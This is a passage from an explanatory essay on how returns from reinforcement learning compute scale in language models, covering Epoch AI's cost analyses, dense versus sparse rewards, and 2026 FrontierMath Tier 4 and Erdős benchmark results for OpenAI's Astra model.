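Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence is limited, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few points. The slope can also change. ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost, and more varied tasks may have helped since then.

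Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often more cost-effective for problems a model can already solve. But the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December.

If a better starting model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt provides about 40 times as much information. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model, Scout, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The better model takes more compute to pretrain, which offsets some of the saving.

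Another option is denser feedback. A verifier that runs ten unit tests and reports each result separately can provide up to 10 bits per program. AlphaZero gets far more than that from each game. The game's result (win, loss or draw) provides at most 1.6 bits, but the search targets add information at every move, which requires extra compute.

Partial credit helped with the DELTA puzzles, but progress then stalled until the researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Khatri and colleagues leave dense rewards for future work, so their curves don't show whether such rewards would raise the limit on performance or only help models approach it faster.

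### Frontier systems in late 2026

The best models have improved quickly on Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on version 2 of the test. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra has also solved the last remaining problem.

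OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so access alone is unlikely to explain a score of 98%. But the test can no longer measure improvement, because almost all of its problems have been solved.

Unsolved problems leave more room for improvement, and their answers can't have leaked. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Astra had produced ten new mathematical results with proofs checked in Lean, though none had been peer reviewed. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. However, a list of successes doesn't show how often the model fails.

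*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems beforehand so that failures would count. The list has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Astra solved two problems (3%), although it scored close to the maximum on another mathematics test.

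People and AI systems using other methods or larger budgets have since solved more of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The training data for the models Epoch AI had tested ended no later than June, before any of these solutions existed.

The speed of progress varies by domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

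These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems had reached a general ceiling in 2025. They don't refute Ord's claim, which was about the returns from more reinforcement learning compute. Astra's gains could have come from better pretraining, more inference, new training problems or a more efficient algorithm. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and it hasn't published its training method. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning compute would require training the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing each version with the same amount of inference compute.
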